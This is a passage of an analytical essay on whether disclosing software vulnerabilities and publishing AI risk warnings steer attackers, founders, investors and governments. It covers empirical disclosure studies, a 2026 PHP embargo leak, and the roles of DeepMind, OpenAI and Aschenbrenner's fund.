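| Coordinated disclosure | The vendor, then the public after an agreed delay | Users hear of the flaw when they can fix it | The news leaks, or the vendor stalls |
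| No disclosure | Only the finder | Attackers learn nothing, and a government can use the flaw for spying | Someone else finds it while users are still exposed |

In coordinated disclosure, researchers usually give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, according to CyberScoop. The arrangement becomes fragile when many vendors share a flaw. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found one in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Moussouris, who helped him assemble the vendors, recalls in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. The vendors wrote patches that did not make the flaw obvious, but a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out.

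### What publication does to attacks

An attacker deciding whether to exploit a flaw faces a small investment decision. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang model it. In their model, an attacker goes ahead if

κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀.

Here C₀ is the cost of getting a working exploit, κ is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, c is the cost of each attack and ρ is the value of a successful one. The share of machines with the flaw is n, and θ is the share that owners have patched. Publication lowers C₀ and alerts more attackers to the flaw, but it also prompts owners to patch, which raises θ. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

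The three economists set up 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, and counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine weeks spread between November 2002 and December 2003. Flaws that were still secret served as the control group. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per decoy per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48, while publishing and patching a secret flaw together added about 0.25. Attackers seem to have learned from the patches, since the first attack came after an average of 16 days when a flaw was published with a patch and 40 days when it was published without one.

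These estimates are fairly rough. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and other versions of the analysis found effects of different sizes and, for patches, sometimes in the opposite direction. Arora and colleagues also counted attempted attacks, which can rise even as patching reduces the damage.

Bilge and Dumitraș took malicious files that the security company Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched the download records of 11 million computers for earlier copies. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the public learned of the flaw. In *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, Dumitraș calls these durations lower bounds because the first recorded attack may not have been the first attack.

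For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The two periods are not quite comparable, since the researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. But the increases were often so large that the change of measure is unlikely to explain them. Disclosure led to widespread use of tools that a few attackers had used selectively.

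Disclosure also destroys the value of a secret exploit to the people who already have it. Bilge and Dumitras mention sellers who are paid in instalments, each due only if the flaw is still unpatched. Some attackers therefore hurry when they expect disclosure. Attackers used one flaw against the security firm RSA in 2011, and sent the exploit file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed.

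*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), a later study, bears more directly on how steering works. It compares flaws that finders disclosed fully with those they disclosed through a more limited process. Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the target population, but their total volume was about the same. In terms of the three sizes of steering effect, full disclosure brought attacks forward without adding much to their total. The study did not include flaws that finders never disclosed, so it cannot show what would have happened without disclosure.

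### Pressure on vendors

Supporters of full disclosure accept that it brings more attacks, but they argue that vendors neglect flaws that nobody knows about. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues tested this using data from the early 2000s and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses the team's published data, shows that in the raw numbers, however, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. This is probably because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first. If so, the seriousness of the flaw influenced both the form of disclosure and the speed of repair, a problem related to reverse causation.

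The blogger then tries to adjust for severity and concludes that private reports led to patches that took 35% longer. But in the type of model he uses, a positive coefficient normally means a quicker patch, so his output appears to support the opposite conclusion. He also describes the model's fit as very poor. The larger published study is better evidence that publicity speeds up vendors, but its results come from a time when many vendors had no regular process for handling reports.

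### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on whether anyone else will find it. In 2017, two teams estimated how often flaws are independently rediscovered and got very different answers.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines how many of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, collected by a private group of exploit developers between 2002 and 2016, had since become public. Others had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year, and 40% after 14 years. On average, a vulnerability and its exploit lasted 6.9 years before becoming public.

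Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They collected more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and looked for flaws that more than one person had reported. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

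Much of the difference comes from where the teams looked. Herr and his colleagues studied popular software whose vendors welcomed and often paid for reports, so many people were searching the same code at once, sometimes with the same tools. Professional exploit developers have reason to look for flaws that others will miss and to keep quiet about them. The two teams also counted different events. RAND's figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, as a rival intelligence agency would. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism and adds that RAND's collection was small and may have been unusual. The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal or keep the flaws it holds.

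At least one exploit seller thought RAND's findings were already out of date. He told Motherboard that exploits typically stayed usable for closer to one year than seven, because the industry had grown and patching had become more common. He had a commercial interest, but he was describing recent sales, while some of the flaws RAND studied dated from 2002. For a flaw in well-studied software, the higher estimate is probably the better starting point, though both estimates predate AI that could search code well.

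### The race in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have become much faster since these studies. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck keeps a list of exploited flaws. It found that attackers had used about 29% of the flaws added in 2025 on or before the day the flaws' CVE entries appeared, up from about 24% a year earlier.

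The VulnCheck figure covers only vulnerabilities that someone has exploited, a small minority of those published. It is also weak evidence that publication causes attacks, because an attack that happens before publication must have another origin, such as the attacker's own research or a leak.

Defenders have not sped up to match. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis that found attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

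### China's reporting rule

Governments read vulnerability reports too. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that supply software and network equipment in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The regulations also restrict researchers from publishing details before a patch exists or giving them to foreign organisations other than the supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, to the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry.

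Officials can use early reports to warn hospitals and power companies. They can also use them for hacking, since most vendors need far longer than 48 hours to write a patch. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This sharing is good evidence that people who run hacking operations can see the reports.

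The evidence that Chinese agencies use the vulnerabilities reported to them is weaker. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China-based groups had used more zero-days over the previous year, and that this probably reflected the first year of China's new vulnerability-reporting rule. But Chinese agencies were already investing heavily in hacking, and security firms were getting better at spotting zero-days. Nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular report filed under the rule.

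An older case shows that such a transfer can happen. In November 2018, a Chinese researcher won a prize at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, for an exploit that could break into an iPhone. According to *MIT Technology Review*, American officials concluded that Chinese intelligence used the exploit against Uyghurs before Apple released a patch in January 2019. The contest supplied a working exploit, though, which is much more useful than a typical bug report.

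In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether a leak from its programme that gives security firms early warning of software flaws had helped Chinese hackers attack SharePoint, its document-sharing software. It then stopped giving sample exploit code to participants in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government.

China's agencies would hack foreign networks with or without the rule. Any steering effect is therefore likely to be that they get flaws faster and more cheaply, because they have less need to search for or buy them. The rule could reduce spending on research into new flaws while increasing the number of attacks.

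### The PHP emergency of October 2026

One coordinated disclosure in 2026 went wrong in several of the ways these studies describe. The programming language PHP is used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). Two related flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

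The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem that outside auditors had found. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The security team, which worked by consensus, stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake. Another firm, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August. The danger had been theoretical for two years, and the foundation made the repair its top priority only on 11 August, when it learned of a working attack.

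The finders, the PHP team and the companies that distribute PHP had agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. Two days earlier, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' CVE numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, the user later said they had not known about the embargo. The security company watchTowr then confirmed the flaws were real, Calif mistakenly posted a video of an attack, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. More than six hours before the new release time, Chainguard, a company that distributes software, published its own copies of PHP with the fix included, so anyone could compare them with the old ones.

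Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attacks had already begun. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argued that the reports of early attacks did not hold up, and the PHP Foundation said it had found no functional public exploit. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. The accounts are compatible if someone had a private exploit or if the attempt failed. The forum post cannot have prompted the attempt, which came three days earlier, but a leak from the growing group of people who knew about the flaws could have.

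The PHP2Shell rumours were not much use to defenders. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says they were right about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of the details people needed to decide what to do. Many operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all. Meanwhile, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

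Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported widespread attempted attacks shortly after the release. But SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, and that no mass exploitation had come to light. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low number of known break-ins cannot settle that question, because the alarm led people to patch quickly and take sites offline.

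Publicity from the episode may also have directed bug hunters towards PHP. Two days after the October patches, someone published another serious flaw in it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). In November the project fixed seven critical flaws, one of which arose from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). These discoveries could also have come from audits that several firms had begun before the leak, or from the foundation's scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year.

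### What AI bug finding changes

Lorenc said his team needed only a hint to find the flaws. By his account, one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and the team found the same bugs that night with a frontier AI model. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris writes. In Bostrom's terms, the remark was an attention hazard because it contained no details but showed a capable searcher where to look. Lorenc was defending his company when he said this, and Chainguard also received the patch in confidence as a distributor, so his account doesn't prove that the hint was enough. It is still plausible because Calif and OpenAI reported the same mistake on the same day.

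RAND's estimate that others find under 1% of flaws within 90 days looks far too low for software that several AI-equipped teams are examining at once. PHP is a single case, however, and its finders were not fully independent, because Calif was working under an OpenAI programme to audit important free software. Nobody can derive a general rate from it. Still, it is fairly clear that rediscovery is becoming more common, since many people can now point similar models at the same code.

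When flaws are rediscovered more often, a government or company that keeps one secret has less time before someone else finds it, and users are exposed throughout. This weakens the case for saying nothing and strengthens the case for telling the vendor immediately. It does not support telling the public immediately as strongly, because the same models help attackers turn a vague notice or a patch into an exploit, which leaves users less time to install the patch.

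AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities more than fixing them. The PHP team released its patches 71 days after Calif's report, even with people working through weekends. Between July and October, it also dealt with more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report before deciding on it. They use AI to help sort reports and check exploits, but a person works on every patch.

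A long embargo gives the team fixing a flaw more time, but each new finder and distributor who joins the embargo makes a leak more likely. If models become as good at writing safe patches as at finding flaws, embargoes could shrink to a few days and much of this problem would go away. Owners of affected systems would still have to install the patches, which typically takes months, according to Moody's.

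### Where the comparison with AI warnings breaks down

A software vendor can usually fix a flaw in its product. Publishing the flaw may bring a burst of attacks, but each installed patch leaves attackers with one fewer vulnerable machine. Strategic ideas often have no equivalent fix. If a report persuades a defence ministry that automated hacking will decide future wars, no vendor can release a patch to reverse that effect. Delaying publication of such an idea, as coordinated disclosure does for software flaws, would help only if someone could use the delay to prepare a defence.

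An attacker may need only an afternoon and almost no money to reuse a published exploit, so a response within days is unsurprising. Building a new capability can take a budget, specialist staff and several years, and officials may reject it at any stage. The increases that Bilge and Dumitras measured are therefore weak evidence of how often a risk report leads to a new programme. Their study also concerns specific flaws, which are closer to data hazards, whereas most AI risk reports contain general ideas.

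Some AI safety documents resemble bug reports. A researcher who finds a way around one model's safeguards can tell its developer, who can often fix the problem before publication. The vulnerability studies apply fairly well to that case. They are a poor guide to the effects of publishing a list of dangerous capabilities that future models might have, because the readers who matter for such a list are founders, investors and ministries choosing what to build.

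## AI risk writing and the people who founded and funded AI companies

Several founders of leading AI companies had read warnings about AI before they started building it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who argues that such AI would probably kill everyone. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, another AI company, get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

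If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings about AI led to the founding of four of the companies whose products he fears most. His essays inspired a founder of DeepMind, and he introduced the company to an investor. DeepMind's progress then alarmed Elon Musk and Altman, who had both read Bostrom on the dangers of AI, and they founded OpenAI to compete with it. Seven of OpenAI's leaders later left and founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. The more likely each of these steps was to happen anyway, the smaller the effect of the warnings.

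### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company with Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel was already funding Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, and he became one of DeepMind's first backers.

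Legg himself credits Ray Kurzweil with the idea. He told TIME that more than two decades ago, while working as a software engineer, he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an optimistic forecast rather than a warning, and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this prediction seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003, seven years before DeepMind was founded. Yudkowsky may have strengthened Legg's ambition. But according to Hagey, Yudkowsky began by advocating faster progress toward superhuman AI, so his early influence on others may have been closer to encouragement than to alarm.

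The introduction to Thiel probably mattered more, because few investors would have considered funding AGI in 2010. Legg used to bring up AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, since many people found it "completely bonkers".

Even without the introduction to Thiel, a team as strong as DeepMind's could probably have found backers by March 2013. By then Google had bought the tiny company set up by three Toronto researchers, who had shown in 2012 that neural networks could recognise images far better than rival methods. The introduction may therefore have brought DeepMind's funding forward by two or three years, and possibly much less. It also came through a personal contact. Yudkowsky's writing had helped to gather a circle of people interested in superhuman AI, but Thiel did not need to read about the dangers of AI to meet DeepMind's founders.

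Thiel seems to have stayed interested in AI but stopped worrying about it. Gizmodo reports that in a later series of lectures, he described the Antichrist of the 21st century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

### OpenAI and the email of 25 May 2015

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that whoever built one first might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, praised it on his blog in February 2015. Both men almost certainly knew of the warning before they planned a company.

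*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the proposal. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

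The email mentions neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky, but Altman takes it for granted that someone might want to stop AI, and the books and essays may well have given him that idea. His reason for building it is that Google would otherwise build it first. The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival, but Google was ahead, unlike wartime Germany.

Later messages focus on the competition. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk wanted a much bigger figure than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and proposed a commitment of $1 billion. By launch day, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad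 news if DeepMind won.

In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a blog post, "Should AI Be Open?", which argued that giving away AI research might help a reckless developer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the argument for the other founders and partly agreed with it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The blog post may have influenced what OpenAI later published, but nothing in the exchange suggests that it changed what the company planned to build.

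### What the founders said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to found, and the case came to trial in April 2026. He told the jury that he had quarrelled in 2015 with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who did not share his fears about AI and called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk said (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He added that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

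Musk had good reason to tell the story this way, because his lawsuit depended on his having given money for a charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's safety concerns seemed to grow stronger whenever someone else was in charge. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Musk acknowledged that xAI, which he founded in 2023, is a for-profit company.

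Some of the testimony was about 2018, when Musk left OpenAI to work on AI at Tesla. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse quote Brockman, who recalled Musk saying at his farewell meeting that he would not work on safety and that "the most important thing was catching up". Brockman said Musk's reason was that there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves were not. Josh Achiam, another OpenAI employee, remembered that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he worried that someone else would do the wrong thing with it. When Achiam objected that racing was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass.

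Brockman and Achiam were testifying for a company in which Brockman holds a stake worth about $30 billion and Achiam one worth more than $50 million. But their account matches Musk's emails from the period. In one, he called Tesla the only path to being a counterweight to Google. Altman testified that Musk had also written that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If Brockman and Achiam are right, Musk used the fear of dangerous AI in the wrong hands to argue for going faster and leaving safety until later.

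On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, so the court did not settle who was telling the truth about the founding.

### Other reasons to start an AI company in 2015

The 2012 image-recognition results would have drawn people into AI even if nobody had written about its dangers. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. They trained their network on two graphics cards made for computer games. Anyone who followed the field could see that the method worked and that the hardware was cheap enough to try it. These results cannot explain why Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010, but they are a strong rival explanation for the founding of OpenAI. Sutskever went from that experiment to Google and then to OpenAI.

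Google and Facebook were already paying heavily for researchers, according to Brockman's notes from February 2016. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Fear of AI probably didn't drive this spending, since Mark Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, called Musk's fears "hysterical", and Page, if Musk's story is accurate, was untroubled by them.

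Some of the founders also had long-standing ambitions in AI. Musk has said that in college, about two decades before *Superintelligence* was published, he listed AI as one of five things that would most affect the future of humanity. Hassabis designed computer games with simulated characters as a teenager and later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain produces intelligence.

Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky also deserves some suspicion. He posted it less than three months after launching ChatGPT, when Yudkowsky was one of the loudest critics of companies like his. His claim that Yudkowsky's warnings had sped up AI made Yudkowsky look self-defeating and implied that OpenAI had grown out of a concern for safety. Altman had no first-hand knowledge of how DeepMind got its money, although Hagey's reporting supports him there. He did have first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's origins,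 but he was recalling them almost eight years later. His private email of May 2015 is better evidence, and it supports the weaker claim that he thought AI was dangerous and inevitable and did not want Google to have it.

Warnings probably affected whether Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015, because Musk paid for much of it and repeatedly expressed fear of DeepMind in his messages. Their effect on how soon the world got powerful AI is much less clear. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and Google had a chatbot of its own before ChatGPT but had not opened it to the public. OpenAI may have sped up AI most by releasing ChatGPT in late 2022, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats as the start of an AI "arms race". Without OpenAI that race might have started a year or two later, though nobody can date it with any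 confidence.

### Ideas, introductions and money

Ideas, introductions and money leave different kinds of record, and the evidence for one is often cited as if it proved the others.

| | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Legg credits Kurzweil's forecast. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky inspired a founder. | Musk and Altman both recommended *Superintelligence* in public. Altman later credited Yudkowsky. |
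| Introductions | Yudkowsky helped to connect the company with Thiel. | Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress, according to Hagey. Musk's name opened doors at Microsoft. |
| Money | Thiel invested early. Google bought the company in 2014. | Musk gave $38 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. |

People who worried about AI supplied a good deal of the early money for OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, under 4% of the $1 billion he had wanted to announce, but KTVU describes him as its main funder in its first years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI risk as a priority, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who traces his concern about AI to Yudkowsky's essays, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn is probably the clearest case of an investor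 who read about the danger before directly funding a developer. He has said he invested partly to gain some influence over how these companies behaved.

The later, much larger sums came from companies with commercial reasons. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that his company took an interest in OpenAI because Google's advances in chips and AI were leaving Microsoft behind. It would therefore be a mistake to count Microsoft's billions as investment steered by Bostrom's book. Small early sums can still matter a great deal, though, if they keep a laboratory going until a company like Microsoft notices it.

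### Did concern about AI speed it up?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much of the work on alignment, which tries to make AI do what its makers intend, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give to whoever uses it, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would still be dangerous in that way, and it would be much easier to sell than one that didn't obey.

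In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique partly because they wanted to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to turn a model that merely continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions. This example supports Nielsen's claim about research better than it supports any claim about published warnings, although the warnings had persuaded some of the researchers to enter the field.

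Defenders of the founders reply that somebody was going to build these systems, and that people who take the danger seriously lead the field differently. Some evidence supports this. In November 2015, Altman planned to have OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Legg led DeepMind's work on the technical safety of AGI. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in 2026 that about 200 people there work on safety. If Facebook alone had led the field, under a chief executive who thought the fears hysterical, there might have been fewer people working on safety.

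The founders' defence is less convincing when the pressure on these companies comes from one another. Musk was ready to put safety aside because he feared DeepMind, whose chief scientist shared many of his worries. OpenAI gave up its purely non-profit structure because it needed more money for computing power to keep up with Google. Safety staff and good bylaws are valuable, but so are extra years to solve the safety problem, and people outside these companies lost those years too. The defence is fairly easy to accept if OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by only a few months, but much harder if it did so by three years.

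### From *Situational Awareness* to a hedge fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left a research job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027, that AI companies were guarding their secrets badly, and that nobody yet knew how to control an AI much smarter than its makers. He also predicted that companies would build an enormous number of data centres and that electricity would be one of the main constraints. *AI 2027*, a scenario that other forecasters published the following year, covers similar ground, but Aschenbrenner also set up a hedge fund to invest based on his forecast.

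The link between this essay and the fund is unusually clear because the essay's author founded the fund and gave it the same name. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the fund started with roughly $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Its holdings closely followed the essay's forecast. In March 2026 its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and it had also bought shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, according to Fortune (2026). It also held shares in crypto-mining companies because their sites already had the electricity that AI data centres need.

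Very little of this money went to anyone building AI. When a fund buys listed shares, it pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase may help the company indirectly, because a higher share price lets it raise new money on better terms later, but a single buyer's effect is usually small. A developer receives money when it issues new shares, as private companies do in a funding round, but not when investors trade existing private shares among themselves.

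The fund owned private stakes in Anthropic, the chip designer MatX and Fluidstack, which builds AI data centres. CFi.CN's *AI天才基金巨亏后清仓 仍紧握50亿Anthropic股份* (2026) put the Anthropic stake's market value at about $5 billion at the end of July. Anthropic's price had risen steeply, so the fund had probably paid much less, and only the money it spent on new shares would have gone to Anthropic.

The fund's headline figures can also overstate its investment in AI. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) examines a regulatory filing that showed $13.68 billion in holdings at face value. About 62% of that, $8.46 billion, was in put options on chip companies, which gain value when the share price falls. Citing the full $13.68 billion as money that the essay steered into AI would count a large bet against AI chipmakers as an investment in them.

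The fund had also borrowed heavily, reportedly holding about four dollars of investments for each dollar of its own. In July 2026, several of its main holdings fell by more than 30% within a month. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) describes how the fund offered part of that stake to a handful of firms on 29 July, with a 12-hour deadline. The fund could not hold an open auction because Anthropic must approve any transfer of its private shares. Fortune (2026) reported that, despite the article's title, the deal fell apart. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the listed portfolio the next morning at more than 10% below its market value.

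*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter dated 24 November in which Aschenbrenner reported the fund's losses to investors. The fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the third quarter after fees, but it was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September because it had reportedly gained 439% in the first half. An investor who started the year with $100 would have had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September.

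In the same letter, Aschenbrenner predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and expects most of today's companies to lose their value along the way. He remains enthusiastic about Anthropic and expects Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to do badly. The fund has stopped borrowing and is not accepting new money for now. Since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the fund has held about 70% of its portfolio in listed companies and 30% in private ones, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026).

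Borrowing on that scale can ruin an investor who is right about the long run, so the losses do not show that the forecast was wrong. They are also weak evidence about whether the essay steered investment. The essay clearly helped Aschenbrenner attract a few hundred million dollars, and the fund's success later attracted more. Other investors did not need the essay to persuade them. The trading firm Jane Street, which had a stake in the fund, had also invested early in both Anthropic and CoreWeave on its own account (Fortune, 2026). With so many buyers for the same shares, the companies would have raised most of their money without the essay.

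### Do warnings work as advertising?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. He argues that critics often accept a company's boasts about its product and turn them into something frightening. If a critic says that an advertising company can control people's minds, the company's customers may conclude that its advertisements work very well. Applied to AI, the complaint is that warnings of human extinction make the product seem more impressive. Some critics say the same of safety policies that promise precautions once a company's models become dangerously capable, since these policies imply that the company expects to build such models.

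OpenAI's founding emails provide good evidence that a safety mission can attract staff. Musk wrote three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". When DeepMind threatened to make counteroffers, Altman reported that the new recruits were cheerful because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Founding team members received a $275,000 salary and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups, while Facebook had offered one of them more than four times that salary. Part of the attraction was the promise to publish research openly and the chance to work with Sutskever. Still, the founders plainly believed that their message about benefiting humanity was worth a lot of money when they could not match Google's pay.

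The evidence that warnings attract investors is weaker. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version because of the risk of misuse, a decision that drew worldwide press coverage. Microsoft invested $1 billion five months later. That timing is consistent with the warning having worked as advertising, but Scott testified that Microsoft invested because it feared falling behind Google. He also recalled seeing nothing at OpenAI's offices at the time that matched Microsoft's commercial interests. He was testifying from memory in a lawsuit in which Microsoft was a defendant, so a memo from 2019 would be better evidence.

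The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" to call the extinction warnings a corporate publicity stunt. He said such concerns are decades old, far older than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they are mostly frightened of what they are building and would like something to stop the race.

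The history supports Krueger's view. Most AI researchers dismissed Legg's predictions when he was making them, and mentioning extinction would have been a poor way for a company to impress customers in 2010. Warnings also carry commercial risks because they invite regulation and put the public off. In a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which TIME cites, 62% of Americans said they were concerned about AI and 21% said they were excited.

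Krueger's argument is about motive, but a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. A pension fund or a talented graduate may be drawn to a company by the thought that its product could change the world, whether or not the chief executive worries about it. The same is true when the warning comes from someone with nothing to sell. Investors' notes from the funding rounds would show how often this happens, but very few are public.

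## How governments responded to published warnings about AI

A government that takes a warning about AI seriously can outspend any of the investors who backed OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also block exports, give orders to companies and pay for secret work, so its response is harder for outsiders to measure.

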